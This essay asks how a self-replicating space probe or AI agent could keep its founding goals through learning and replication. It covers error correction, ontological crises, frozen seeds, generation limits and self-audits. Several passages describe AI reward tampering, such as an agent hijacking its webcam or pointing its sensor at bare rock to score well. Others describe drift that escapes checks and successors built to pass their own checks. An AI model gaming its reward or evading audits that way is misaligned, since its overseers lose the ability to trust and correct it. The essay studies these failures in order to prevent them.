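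Forethought describes a scheme that splits a computation into parts, runs each part on several pieces of hardware, and passes on the most common result. This parallel work is practical because the hardware needed grows with the logarithm of the number of operations. Going from a million operations to a trillion only doubles it. The scheme requires discrete numbers, which nearly all AI systems already use.

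A designer can make the voting circuit very small and build it from sturdier parts than the memory, so that random damage seldom affects it. But the operational layer could target that circuit directly if it tried to change the specification, so redundancy protects much better against accidents than against the probe itself.

### Is intact storage enough for a machine that learns?

Forethought would store much more than three sentences, because writing records too little of what people think. For example, nobody today can work out what the Bible's writers would have thought of dilemmas created by new technology. A stored AI that had discussed many hard cases with its makers could give answers about new ones. Redundancy can protect the AI's file as well as it protects a sentence, but it can't ensure that the AI interprets a new case as its makers would have.

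Formation Research, which studies how bad outcomes might become permanent, accepts the storage argument but treats it as a warning, because error correction would preserve a harmful goal as faithfully as a good one. The group suggests building in some instability, for example by adding random noise to a neural network's parameters while it runs, or by restarting the system at regular intervals. It acknowledges that noise would probably make the system less capable, and that a built-in restart would fail if the system could modify its own architecture. Noise also seems a poor remedy for a probe, since a random change to a flawed goal is much more likely to break it than to improve it.

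People disagree about whether error correction is enough for a machine that writes new code as it learns. Optimists point out that redundancy makes copying errors many orders of magnitude rarer in computers than in animals, and that the founding goals would take up very little storage. The star charts, engineering data and capable AI that a probe needs might fill exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and its final instructions might add one part in a billion. Optimists therefore think a probe could carry those instructions intact through billions of years of expansion and then act on them.

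Critics reply that this protects only the old code. A probe that adapts to unfamiliar star systems has to write new code, which has no original to compare it with. If the example probe writes a routine to classify vapour from icy moons, that routine will differ from the launch software even if it is correct, so a difference doesn't indicate a mistake. Error correction will then preserve any mistake in the routine.

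The critics also doubt that a short instruction could govern a huge body of code optimised for expansion, and argue that an instruction detailed enough to do so would have to be long. They add that probes freer to change their code might multiply faster than probes that guard against every change.

A checksum can't assess new code, as the critics say, but the probe could run an intact copy of its launch software, even long after launch, to evaluate the new routine. The optimists admit that this wouldn't cover every change that learning might bring, but the software doing the evaluation would not have drifted.

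The critics also claim that any method of keeping a machine aligned with its goals is a form of error correction, because it takes in signals, compares them with an internal reference and issues corrections, and that it must therefore share the limits of error correction. The description is fair, but it doesn't show that every such method must eventually fail. Von Neumann's limits concern components that fail at random, and carrying each signal on a bundle of lines overcomes the worst of those limits. A stored program that evaluates new code has a different problem, because it may run perfectly and still evaluate the code wrongly. More copies wouldn't help, since identical programs given the same evidence would make the same mistake.

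## Does an unchanged specification keep its meaning as the system learns?

Error correction can keep the words "disturb no living world" intact for a billion years, but learning can still change what the probe counts as living. How easily this happens depends partly on the form in which the makers store the goal.

### Five ways to store a goal

Written rules take up almost no memory and people can easily check them, but something has to interpret every term. *OPINE-World* (2026) presents a system that repeats this interpretation in each new setting. The system plays ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, and keeps its goal as a description in ordinary language. At a new level, it converts that description into true-or-false requirements about the objects it finds there, so the goal can still apply when all the objects change. But the system also observes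 rewards from the game, which can expose a mistaken description, and an isolated probe has no equivalent feedback.

A utility function over a world model avoids the vagueness of words, because the makers assign a number to each state the model can represent. But de Blanc points out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) that programmers can do this by hand only if they understand the model, and they may not understand one that the agent has learned from experience. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that AI agents do learn their world models in training, and it gives a method for inferring such a model from an agent's behaviour. The method recovers only the parts of the model relevant to a utility function the observers already know, so it might find no concept of life in an agent whose tasks never depended on one.

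The makers could instead write evaluation code that scores the probe's sensor readings directly, since the set of possible readings stays the same however much the model changes. AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Marcus Hutter, works this way and tries to maximise the values arriving in its reward channel. De Blanc objects that any such signal is only a proxy for what the makers want to happen in the world, and that the agent may try to manipulate it. The Arbital article *Ontology identification problem* gives the example of an agent that wants pictures of diamonds and gets them by taking over its own webcam. A probe meant to leave life undisturbed could likewise earn a perfect score by keeping its spectrometer pointed at bare rock.

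Evaluation code could also inspect the model's contents. Arbital suggests a program that searches the model for anything with the right structure, such as an atom bound to four others of its kind, and runs again whenever the model changes. To write it, the makers would have to know roughly how the future model will represent things.

A fourth option is to store thousands of worked cases labelled "living" or "lifeless" and let the probe infer the rule, but any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. For example, "carbon chemistry that copies itself" and "anything that copies itself and passes on variations" would sort nearly every case on Earth in the same way. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a version of this for trained agents. If two goals call for the same best behaviour in every training situation, training can produce an agent that competently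 pursues the wrong one, and it will do very badly where the two goals diverge.

The last form is the stored mind that Forethought proposes, an AI or perhaps an emulated human. It could carry a huge record of its makers and use it to predict what they would have thought about a new case. But its answers may depend on how someone describes the case to it.

### When the world model changes

De Blanc calls the set of states and objects in an agent's world model its ontology. If the agent replaces its ontology with a better one, a goal defined in the old terms may have no definite value in the new ones, which he calls an ontological crisis. In his example, an agent that knows only classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its makers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model that may not mention atoms. The definition hasn't changed,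 but the agent can no longer calculate the quantity it is supposed to control.

The crisis could also come from an agent finding a more efficient way to represent the same objects, which could break the link to its goal. Arbital expects this to happen much sooner than a revolution in physics. A probe might change its representation just to save memory.

Forbidding the agent to change its ontology has strange results. Arbital gives the example of an agent that wants diamonds and can only consider worlds made of classical atoms. When it sees evidence of quantum physics, the simplest explanation available to it is a giant computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates a quantum world and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to make diamonds outside the simulation, and nobody can say what it would do in our world.

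A milder rule would let the agent build any model but assign value only in the old model's terms. The agent would then need a translation from the new model back to the old one, which de Blanc's method provides.

The method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a table A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The method searches for a map φ that assigns each state in the new model a probability distribution over the states in the old model. The value of a new state is the average value of the old states it maps to, weighted by those probabilities.

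To find φ, de Blanc also introduces a map in the other direction, here written ψ, and adjusts both until each model can imitate the other as closely as possible. With 0 for the old model, 1 for the new one, and D for the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the measure of mismatch used in the trilemma proof), the quantity to minimise is

Σₓ [ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) ] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

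The terms in the sum compare predictions about what each action does. For instance, ψT₀ˣφ translates a new state into old terms, predicts the action's effect there, and translates the result back. The last two terms compare predictions about the sensors.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells. The agent wants to stand at the right end, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The third column below shows the values given by the best map from ten runs of the search. The last column applies the same map to a goal De Blanc didn't consider, standing in the third cell of the four-cell model.

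| New cell | Matching old cell | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The goal of standing at the right end is unchanged. The other goal now gives the middle cell half the full score, although whoever set that goal never mentioned a middle cell.

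De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, limited to this class of models and impractical for large ones. The corridor needs 40 probabilities for the two maps, whereas two models with a million states each would need two trillion. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same, which would be a problem for probes that build successors with better instruments. He hoped that a programmer would specify a whole family of models and have the goal translated to all of them before switching the agent on. An isolated probe would then have translations only for the models its makers had foreseen.

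A deeper limitation is that the formula contains nothing about value. It matches states that behave alike and look alike to the sensors, so the translation could erase a difference the makers cared about if that difference hardly affects behavior or sensor readings.

### Which concepts carry over?

Some concepts should survive a change of model without any special method. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove in *Natural Latents* that a concept in one model can always be recovered from another model that makes the same predictions about some set of observations, provided the concept has two properties. Any single part of the observations must be enough to determine the concept (redundancy), and once its value is known, the parts must carry no further information about each other (mediation). They also prove that nothing weaker gives the same guarantee, though approximate versions of both properties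 give an approximate one.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any large chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about one chunk by examining a distant one. De Blanc's thermostat agent may therefore be at less risk than his example suggests. Its two models can describe atoms differently, as long as they describe the observations that reveal the temperature in the same way.

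Wentworth and Lorell also cite evidence that different learners tend to form similar concepts. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, and different neural networks seem to develop similar internal representations. This is a good reason to expect that a probe would still recognise a forest after revising its theory of chemistry. But the evidence comes from people and networks that learned about Earth, so it may not apply to a probe learning about other planets.

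A commenter on the Arbital article argues that the problem is an artefact of the diamond example, which leads people to define the goal by hand in a fixed model. If an agent learned what a programmer is from its perceptions, the same learning process could find programmers again under a new theory of physics. That seems right for things the agent has good examples of, but learning helps less with something unlike all the examples.

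### The probe finds something in between

Suppose the probe finds a mat of mineral crystals in a warm lake beneath the ice of a moon, lying over the moon's best ore. The crystals draw energy from a hot spring and pass on defects, and over millions of years the defects that speed up growth have become more common. The mat has no cells, no genes and almost no carbon. The probe's makers thought of living things as carbon-based cells and of lifeless things as matter that doesn't inherit anything, so the mat fits neither idea.

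Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee doesn't apply here. On Earth, almost any measurement of an organism gives the same answer about whether it is alive, but the mat's growth suggests life and its composition suggests geology. The launch model and the present one also assign different probabilities to the observations, since the launch model would have given such a mat almost no chance of existing.

De Blanc's method would still return a number. If it matched the mat half to "living" and half to "lifeless", and the utility function deducted 1,000 points for disturbing a living world, the deduction for disturbing the mat would be 500. If mining the ore added 600 points, the probe would mine. If the match were 70% living, the deduction would be 700 and the probe would leave the mat alone. The decision would depend on how closely the two models' behaviour matches, which has little to do with what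 the makers cared about. Arbital advises against optimising for a mixture of possible meanings like this and says the agent should ask its programmers, which an isolated probe can't do.

More study of the mat might not help. In an example from Arbital, an agent that wants diamonds discovers neutrons and has to decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, counts as carbon. Arbital compares this to people who come to see minds as made of parts and have to decide how much to care about chimpanzees, which have only some of the parts of a human mind. In both cases the facts may be clear, but redefining the category in terms of the parts still requires a value judgment. The probe likewise decides whether to protect the mat or allow mining when it redefines life, because "anything that inherits variations" includes the mat and "carbon-based cells"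 does not.

*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016) argues that this problem is really a range of problems, which differ in difficulty and need different methods. One broad class involves changes of granularity, as in the corridor, where the new model divides the same space more finely. Dividing "living" and "lifeless" more finely, however, would not determine where the probe should put the mat.

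### Would a separate file protect the goals?

Anchoring would be easy if the probe's goals were stored in a separate file that learning never changed, because the probe's makers would only have to protect that file. Forethought's more elaborate precautions matter mainly for an AI whose goals are spread throughout the way it thinks.

Even a cleanly separated file has to refer to things outside it. Forethought notes that most goals depend on other concepts the AI has, and considers shifts in those concepts an especially difficult cause of drift. For example, the file might contain "living: −1,000 if disturbed", while the part of the software that classifies things as living keeps learning.

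The model may also depend on the goals. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) gives the example of a cyclist who gets a flat tyre on the way to meet a friend. The cyclist's immediate goal becomes repairing the bicycle, and this changes their idea of the bicycle because different properties now matter. Similarly, a probe that has spent centuries building factories might come to represent moons mainly by their ore, gravity and depth of ice. If its model stopped tracking the slow chemical changes that would reveal life, the file would still penalise disturbing life, but the probe would hardly ever detect any.

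The makers could freeze the launch version's concept of life along with the file. This would keep its verdicts on familiar cases constant, if the probe could still supply measurements in the form the old classifier requires. But the verdict on the mat would come from software that had never processed anything similar and could not request more information about it.

### Waking the original judge

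A stored mind could ask questions. Forethought proposes keeping one or more minds as judges and restarting them from the original file whenever a hard case comes up. A judge restarted on the icy moon wouldn't have spent centuries dismissing doubtful chemistry as geology, so that experience couldn't have made it drift.

But the judge has to learn about the mat before it can rule on it, and what it learns could influence its values or still allow several answers. It would also get its information from the operational layer, which may have drifted. Two accurate briefings could lead to different rulings if one describes "a mineral deposit with unusual growth patterns" and the other "a population of crystals evolving by natural selection".

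Forethought proposes waking many copies of the judge and giving each a different summary, with the evidence and arguments in a different order. The copies could also advise on how to brief further copies and discuss their conclusions with each other. A probe could do this if the judge fits on its computer, because it can run the copies one after another and has years to decide. The probe should also give the copies access to the raw measurements, since a drifted operational layer might skew every summary it writes.

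For complex goals, Forethought leans towards a central interpreter whose rulings everyone follows, as far as the speed of light allows. Probes in different star systems would have to interpret the goals separately, and even with identical judges, two probes might treat similar mats differently.

### Drift or a proper response to new facts?

Whatever the probe decides about the mat, it will be applying its goal in a way its makers never considered, but that alone doesn't make the decision an instance of drift. Forethought says that the boundary between drift and a proper response to new information depends on the goal, and offers three signs that drift may have occurred.

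One sign is a plain contradiction between the system's original values and its current goals, with the original values clear enough that any sensible listener would see the conflict. If the probe found animals swimming in the lake and decided to drain it for coolant, the launch version would recognise the contradiction at once. Neither ruling on the mat is a plain contradiction, because "living" was never clear enough to settle whether it included the mat.

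Another sign is an objection from a less-informed version of the system. That version reads a short but faithful summary of what the experienced version wants or how it reasons, and becomes confident that the experienced version has broken a rule that the less-informed version never wanted broken. This test would work well on a probe that had begun to class moons as barren because they resembled earlier ones. A fresh copy would probably object to a summary such as "It no longer tests for life if the moon resembles the previous one."

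The difficulty is deciding which summaries are faithful. Forethought admits that a summary that omits a crucial fact can easily make a good decision sound terrible. For example, "It drilled into a moon rich in organic chemistry" sounds like a violation if it leaves out forty years of surveys that found nothing alive. Forethought therefore wants either a strict definition of "faithful" or a very high bar for concluding that the experienced version must be wrong. A high bar would reduce false alarms but also let doubtful cases through. For instance, a fresh copy might have doubts about plans to mine the mat without being confident that anyone had broken a rule.

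The remaining sign is a judgement that depends on something the judges consider irrelevant, such as the order of the arguments. The probe could test for this with three findings about the mat: it inherits defects, it contains almost no carbon, and it has lasted for millions of years. The probe wakes six copies and gives each the findings in one of the six possible orders. Suppose the three copies that hear about inheritance before carbon want to protect the mat, and the other three would allow mining. They all have the same facts, so the order must have made the difference.

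This result would show that the founding goal, as the judge holds it, doesn't settle the case. It wouldn't show that the judges had drifted, since all six have just started from the same file. If all six agreed, the order probably didn't matter, but they could still share a mistake from the original file.

The same test is more useful for detecting drift in the operational layer. Suppose one probe visits a series of barren moons before it finds a mat, and another visits an ocean full of life first. If the first now calls mats geology and the second calls them life, the order of their visits may have shaped their judgments more than the evidence did. A single probe could check for this by giving fresh copies of itself summaries of its past surveys in shuffled order. If the copies seldom reached its present view, that view would be suspect.

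Forethought doesn't claim that such signs would reveal every case. It knows of no credible objection to complete stability, but it hasn't identified and ruled out every possible source of drift.

### Avoiding unsettling information

Forethought suggests that a cautious institution could stop its systems from thinking further about a dilemma that keeps dividing the judges or convincing them that the experienced system has gone wrong. If the institution still had to decide, it would choose an option that was clearly not catastrophic, even if it wasn't the best. For the probe, this would mean leaving the mat alone and building its successor from a barren asteroid, which seems sensible as long as the star system has one.

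Forethought also considers using weak AI systems to recognise the troublesome argument or information and avoid it in future. But such a filter may not recognise new kinds of unsettling discovery. An institution could even give up philosophical investigation, since incoherent values can stay stable if nobody reflects on them.

For this probe, avoidance could also cause the drift it is supposed to prevent. If the probe learned to treat doubtful cases of life as threats to its stability, it would have a reason to shorten its surveys, because the most reliable way to avoid such cases is to stop looking for life. It might then mine living worlds without finding out that they were alive. A safer version of the rule would keep the surveys as thorough as before and restrict only what the probe does after a doubtful result. The probe would record the mat, keep its machines away, and leave open whether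 the mat is alive.

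## Can the copied design stay frozen while the working system learns?

A probe that has learned to treat doubtful moons as geology does not have to pass that habit to its successor. It can build the successor from the seed, which is the frozen design and initial software that the makers put aboard the first probe, and let the new machine learn for itself. Everything the parent has learned then stays in its own operational layer.

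### A description with two uses

Von Neumann set out the logic of this separation in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949. Rocha (2025), in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, describes the scheme as a machine with a builder, a copier, a controller and a stored description of all three. The builder follows the description to make a new machine. The copier copies the description symbol by symbol, without interpreting it, and the new machine receives the copy so that it can reproduce too. Without the separate copying step, the description would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on without end.

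Offspring therefore inherit changes to the description but not changes to the parent. If the example probe retunes its spectrometer, its successor still gets one with the original settings. If radiation damages the description of the spectrometer and nothing repairs it, the parent's spectrometer works as before, but the successor and all its descendants get the altered version.

The biologist August Weismann had made a similar distinction in animals in the late nineteenth century. Germ cells (eggs, sperm and the cells that produce them) carry heredity to the next generation, while body cells die with the animal. A guitarist's children don't inherit calluses, but they may still learn the guitar from their parent. A probe's successor could likewise learn from the probe's log, so designers who freeze the seed still have to decide what else a successor receives.

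According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, von Neumann wanted machines whose useful tasks could grow more complex as they evolved. They would evolve through changes to the description. Designers of a frozen seed keep his separation between the description and the working machine, but try to prevent those changes.

### Designs that cannot evolve

Freitas and Merkle suggest two ways to close it. The first is to store the machine's description as a blueprint, a plan of the finished parts, so that a mistake in the drawing of a bolt mostly just produces a bad bolt. Von Neumann had recommended a recipe, a series of building steps, because an error in an early step can reshape the whole machine while an error in a late one makes a fine adjustment, which gives evolution a wide range of changes to work with. The second way is to give up universal construction, the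 ability to build anything that a description can specify, because a machine that can build only itself has less scope to become something else. Freitas and Merkle also cite the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought mechanical replicators so brittle that making one evolve would be a separate and difficult project.

Ellery and Eiben (2019) suggest in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* that engineers might encode a replicator's design so directly that every mutation breaks it. They point to some evidence for this kind of brittleness in Avida, a software world of self-copying programs, where some programs lose the ability to replicate after any mutation.

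Tipler's plan to have probes reject their own faulty copies achieves the same result more deliberately, and Wiley thinks a simple checksum might be enough. This looks like the better approach for a probe. A checksum rejects altered copies whether or not they would have worked, and it lets the makers keep flexible construction. The example probe needs that flexibility because it will have to make tools for ores its makers never saw.

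The storage medium can also help keep the design fixed. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, proposes weaving an unchanging design into core rope memory, a read-only medium that the Apollo spacecraft carried. A wire running through a small magnetic core stands for 1 and a wire running around it stands for 0, so changing a bit means rewiring the memory. But rope memory is bulky. At the density Ellery gives, 2.5 million bits per cubic metre, a gigabyte would fill 3,200 cubic metres, more than an Olympic swimming pool. Even at ten times that density, it would fill a small house. Rope memory could hold the founding goals and perhaps a compact building plan, but hardly the capable AI that a probe also needs.

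All these measures act on the description, so they stop inherited mutations but don't affect learning. Ellery and Eiben would also prevent learning, by fixing the connection strengths of each machine's neural networks in advance. They admit that this creates a dilemma. Their machines would print the networks as analogue circuits, which vary slightly between printings, so each new network needs some adjustment before it behaves as designed. Even a machine meant not to learn therefore seems to need a small operational layer.

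### Safeguards that depend on a supplier

Freitas and Merkle also describe a broadcast architecture, which has no seed for anyone to alter. The replicating machines carry no blueprint and instead follow instructions that a central sender transmits. Similarly, the ribosomes in a living cell make proteins by following messages from the nucleus. Researchers who blocked one type of message cut production of the matching protein by 98%. The safety comes from keeping the replicator physically apart from something it needs, so whoever controls that thing can stop replication by withholding it.

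The missing thing could also be a material. Ellery and Eiben's project is a self-replicating factory for the Moon, where salt is scarce. The machines would need salt to make magnets, silicone plastics and other essentials, so people on Earth could stop them by cancelling shipments. A depot at the lunar south pole would control tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium in the same way. Ellery and Eiben note that withholding salt wouldn't work on Mars. Neither method would work on an interstellar probe, which has to find everything it needs at its destination. Ellery concludes that error correction is the only one of these safeguards such a probe could use.

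A radio signal can travel further than a shipment of salt. The makers could keep transmitting a signed permission to replicate, and every probe could stop building if it received no valid permission for a century. Nobody has to wait for a reply, so the scheme could in principle work at any distance the signal can cross. But if the makers changed their minds, probes 1,000 light-years away would keep replicating for another 1,100 years. If the makers died out or lost interest in paying for the transmitter, the mission would end.

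Freitas and Merkle quote a much stricter rule of this sort from BattleBots, a televised robot-fighting contest. A robot must cut power to its motors and weapons within one second of losing its remote-control signal. An isolated probe has lost the signal for good, so it would switch off under such a rule.

Broadcasting could still be useful inside a single star system. The probe's mining and factory robots could receive every instruction from a central module that holds the seed, so a robot that strayed could not replicate on its own. But the software that controls the module could drift as easily as before.

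### Counting the generations

Some vetoes are built into the replicator, so nobody has to send them. Freitas and Merkle give the example of a tobacco plant with two added genes, one that stops its seeds from germinating and another that suppresses the first. The plant reproduces normally by itself. If it crosses with ordinary tobacco, the two genes separate and the resulting seeds can't grow.

Ellery proposes giving a probe a counter modelled on telomeres, the protective caps at the ends of chromosomes. A human body cell loses a little of each cap whenever it divides, and it stops after roughly fifty divisions. Germ cells rebuild their caps with an enzyme called telomerase, so their line can continue indefinitely.

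In Ellery's version, a tail of blank memory cells leads into the memory that holds the design. Before replicating, the probe physically removes one cell from its own tail. It builds the successor's blank memory with a tail of the same shortened length, then copies the design across. When no tail remains, replication stops. Ellery prefers removing hardware to lowering a number in software because he considers it more robust. The designers set the limit by choosing the tail's length. He told Universe Today, in *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, that "you just basically plan how many generations you need."

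Ellery calculates that 24 generations, with each machine building two successors per generation, would produce 424 billion machines, enough for the Galaxy. The example probe builds one successor in each system, so the number of probes doubles every round and reaches about 137 billion after 37 rounds, slightly more than one per star. These figures leave out distance. If each voyage covers ten light-years, 37 voyages take a probe at most 370 light-years from home, and the Galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across. Crossing it would take thousands of generations, and a tail long enough to allow that would put no practical cap on the number of probes. The limit makes more sense for a mission to the stars near home.

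The counter can also fail. Ellery thinks it would be reliable for probes that build one successor per generation, as the example probe does. A parent that builds two successors with identical tails needs another counter to track how many it has built, and if that counter sticks, the parent could keep building. He compares this to cancer, in which cells escape their limit, usually by switching telomerase back on (85 to 90% of human tumours show telomerase activity). As a last defence, he would store a computer virus that activates if the parent starts on a third successor. The virus would overwrite the neural networks with settings that only reproduce their own values. He considered setting all the connections to zero instead, but feared that metal whiskers might grow across the gaps and reconnect the circuits.

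A generation limit ends every line of probes, drifted or faithful, after a fixed number of generations, but it doesn't keep any probe faithful to its founding goals.

### What should a successor inherit?

Ellery and Eiben doubt that designers can both allow learning and control it. They write that "partial control is no control", and think it is worse than none because it creates an illusion of safety. They offer this judgement provisionally and cite no evidence for it. A frozen seed beneath a learning operational layer is partial control, so it is worth calculating how much difference the seed could make.

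Designers could let the successor inherit nothing that its parent learned, everything, or only facts that pass a check. Suppose a number x measures how far a probe has drifted by the end of its life, and f is the share of that drift that reaches its successor. For generation n,

xₙ = f · xₙ₋₁ + eₙ

where eₙ is the new drift that the probe adds during its own life. With a fresh start, f is 0. With full inheritance, f is 1. A check on what passes between generations would put f somewhere in between, depending on how much drift slips through with the facts.

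The new drift could take two forms. It might be random, with each lifetime pushing the goals in an unrelated direction by a typical amount (a standard deviation) of 1. Or it might be steady, so that every lifetime adds exactly 1 in the same direction. This is what happens after 100 generations:

| Share of drift inherited | Typical size of random drift | Size of steady drift |
|---|---|---|
| None (fresh start) | 1 | 1 |
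| 10% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 2 |
| 90% | 2.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 6.6 | 63 |
| All | 10 | 100 |

Random drifts partly cancel out. Their variances add up to 100, so the typical total is the square root of 100, or 10, while steady drifts add up to the full 100. Steady drift seems the more likely danger for the example probe, because every probe in the line learns the same way and most visit barren systems, so they would all tend to shorten their surveys.

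A poor check is much better than none. If drift is steady and the check removes a tenth of the accumulated drift in each generation, the total levels off at ten lifetimes' worth, even after a million generations. The model is crude because it treats drift as a single number and assumes that a probe that starts with drifted goals drifts no faster than one that starts with the original ones.

It also ignores the parent, which flies on to another star after the successor leaves. Unless something resets it, the parent keeps its habits, and after 100 systems it could have drifted as far as the hundredth probe in a line that inherits everything. Such veterans would be rare, because the number of probes doubles each round. Half are always new, and only about one in a thousand has already worked in ten or more systems. The makers could eliminate veterans by having each probe build two successors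 and then shut down, and the population would still grow at the same rate. But the instruction to build one successor would have to change, and the probes would need the additional counter that worries Ellery.

Passing on only checked facts is a compromise whose value depends on who can check them and how. If the parent reports that a certain alloy withstands cold, the successor can make a sample and test it with its own instruments and the launch software. But it can't repeat the parent's survey of a moon now ten light-years behind it. The claim that "a short survey is enough" also involves a value judgment, because it depends on how bad it would be to miss something alive.

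True facts can also cause a successor to drift. Suppose the parent passes on accurate records of nine barren star systems but none of its conclusions. If those records led the parent to shorten its surveys, they may well lead the successor to do the same, because it learns in the same way. A safer rule would be to pass on tested facts about materials and machinery, and to keep the survey records for the map without training the successor on them. The successor would then have to relearn whatever the rule held back.

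### What a frozen seed leaves open

Freezing the seed doesn't stop the goals of a running probe from drifting. A probe could drift in its third century and drain an inhabited lake, even though its successor would start with the founding goals. Extreme drift also becomes more likely as the number of probes grows. If drift within a lifetime were normally distributed, the most extreme of 100 billion probes would probably be nearly seven standard deviations from the founding goals, even if none had inherited any drift.

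The seed also copies its own flaws into every probe. Suppose the launch software misreads a spectral line, so that one kind of living world looks sterile. Every probe in the Galaxy would start with that error. A probe that discovered the mistake could correct it for itself, but under a strict rule of fresh starts, its successors would not inherit the correction, just as they would not inherit any faults the probe had acquired. Passing on checked facts might preserve the correction, provided that the successor could confirm it with a test.

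A worse failure occurs if the operational layer can alter the seed or the copier. Drift then becomes heritable, and natural selection can act on it. If an altered probe and its descendants each build two successors per system instead of one, their line triples each round while normal lines double. After 20 rounds the altered line would have grown about 3,300 times as much as a normal one, as long as there were enough free stars. The descendants of a single altered probe among thousands could therefore come to outnumber all the others.

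Locking the seed isn't enough to prevent this, because the operational layer runs the factory, and the factory builds the hardware that will read the seed in the next probe. In 1984 Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a similar problem with an altered compiler (a program that turns readable code into machine instructions). When it compiled a new compiler from clean code, it inserted the same alteration, so inspecting the code would not reveal it. An altered factory could similarly build altered successors from a perfect seed, including successors that pass their own checks.

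Such changes can happen without tampering. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that worn or inaccurate machine tools make slightly worse machine tools, which make worse ones still, "without a single bit being changed" in the probe's computers. In his example, each generation works 95% as well as the one before, and replication fails after 45 generations, when performance drops to 10% of the original. If stars are five light-years apart, the probes would get no further than 225 light-years from home.

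Kowald invented these figures to illustrate the principle. He accepts that sufficiently accurate manufacturing would avoid the collapse, just as errors in living cells settle at a stable level if ribosomes are accurate enough. He argues that real probes would fail for economic reasons, because makers who live for at most a few thousand years would prefer a cheaper probe that replicates quickly to one that can replicate forever. Makers who worry about what their probes will do in a million years would presumably not share that preference.

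Rocha's statement that offspring inherit only changes to the description holds as long as the builder works accurately. A faulty builder can pass its faults down the line even when the description is perfect. A less sensitive spectrometer, for example, is a fault rather than goal drift, but if it makes a probe rarely detect life, the probe will learn from those incomplete observations. Successors could catch some of these faults by calibrating themselves against physical standards that are the same everywhere, such as the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits.

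### AI agents with fixed weights and changing memories

Many AI agents already have a frozen part and a learning part. Their weights (the parameters that training sets) stay fixed while they work, but they keep notes and memories from one job to the next. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) divides such an agent into five layers: its original training, the later training that shapes its conduct, a written description of its role, its memory, and any changes it makes to its weights while in use. The first two layers correspond roughly to a probe's seed.

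Tallam scores how hard each layer is to govern as

g = μ · c · (1 − r) / (o + ε)

where μ is how often the layer changes, c is how strongly it affects behaviour, r is how easily someone can reverse a change, o is how easily someone can observe it, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Each of the four properties runs from 0 to 1. The written self-description changes constantly but scores only 0.02, because people can read it and restore an old version. Memory scores 0.61 and changes to the weights score 0.90. Tallam chose the inputs for illustration and did not measure them. They do make the point that freezing the weights removes only the largest item, and that someone who can read an agent's memories still may not know how those memories will affect its decisions.

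Tallam then ran a small experiment to test whether restoring an agent's self-description would also restore its old behaviour. In the original description, the agent, which ran on GPT-4.1-mini, was instructed to be careful and open about uncertainty. In an edited version, it was instructed to be decisive and keep caveats to a minimum. While using the edited version, the agent built up memories of users who wanted speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories, and gave the agent five ambiguous tasks, such as deciding whether to approve a suspicious payment. Another model, GPT-4.1, rated how strongly the answers showed the decisive style on a scale from 1 to 7.

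The score was 2.0 with the original description and no memories, and 7.0 with the edited description. After the restoration it fell only to 5.4. By this measure, the memories preserved 68% of the change:

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

The agent's answers also stopped matching its own description. The rating for that match fell from 7.0 to 3.6.

Tallam calls the result preliminary, since it comes from one family of models and five tasks. The design is also weak because the memories came from users who said they wanted fast answers with few caveats, and one asked the agent to remember that. An agent with the original, careful description might reasonably have given these users what they asked for. To separate the effect of the edited description from the effect of the requests, Tallam would have needed another group that received the same requests under the original description from the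 start. The experiment shows that restoring one file doesn't restore behaviour when the memories conflict with it, but it doesn't show that the edited description corrupted the memories.

The narrower point also fits the earlier results. Shao and colleagues found that a coding agent became less safe just by reading its own notes, and Menon and colleagues found that agents continued a predecessor's drift.

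For a probe, this makes the inherited log as important as the seed. If the log carried 68% of each parent's drift to its successor (Tallam's figure, used only as an illustration), steady drift would level off at about three lifetimes' worth instead of one. That is far better than 100, but to start fresh, the successor would need an empty memory as well as a clean seed.

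## Can an isolated system check its own goals?

Creating a fresh successor does not correct drift in its parent. Designers can schedule self-audits to catch drift in a machine that keeps running. On Earth, people outside the system would do the checking, but an isolated probe has to carry its own auditor, which may share the faults it is supposed to find.

### The steps of an audit

An auditor needs only a checksum to confirm that the stored words are intact, so most of the audit consists of comparing those words with what the probe does. The log records how long each survey for life lasted, how many successors the probe built and which moons it mined. The auditor can also give the operational layer test cases, such as readings from imaginary moons, and compare its decisions with those of the launch software.

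*SAHOO* (2026), a framework for AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves, combines several such signals into one number, a Goal Drift Index. An index alone could hide the loss of a single goal. For example, a probe that scores 100% on mapping, 100% on replication and 40% on protecting life still averages 80%. SAHOO therefore also enforces separate safety constraints throughout the improvement cycles and guards against a return to hazardous behaviour.

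Something then has to judge whether the differences amount to drift, since there may be good reasons for them. The audit can run at fixed intervals, but it should also run before any action the probe can't undo, such as mining a moon.

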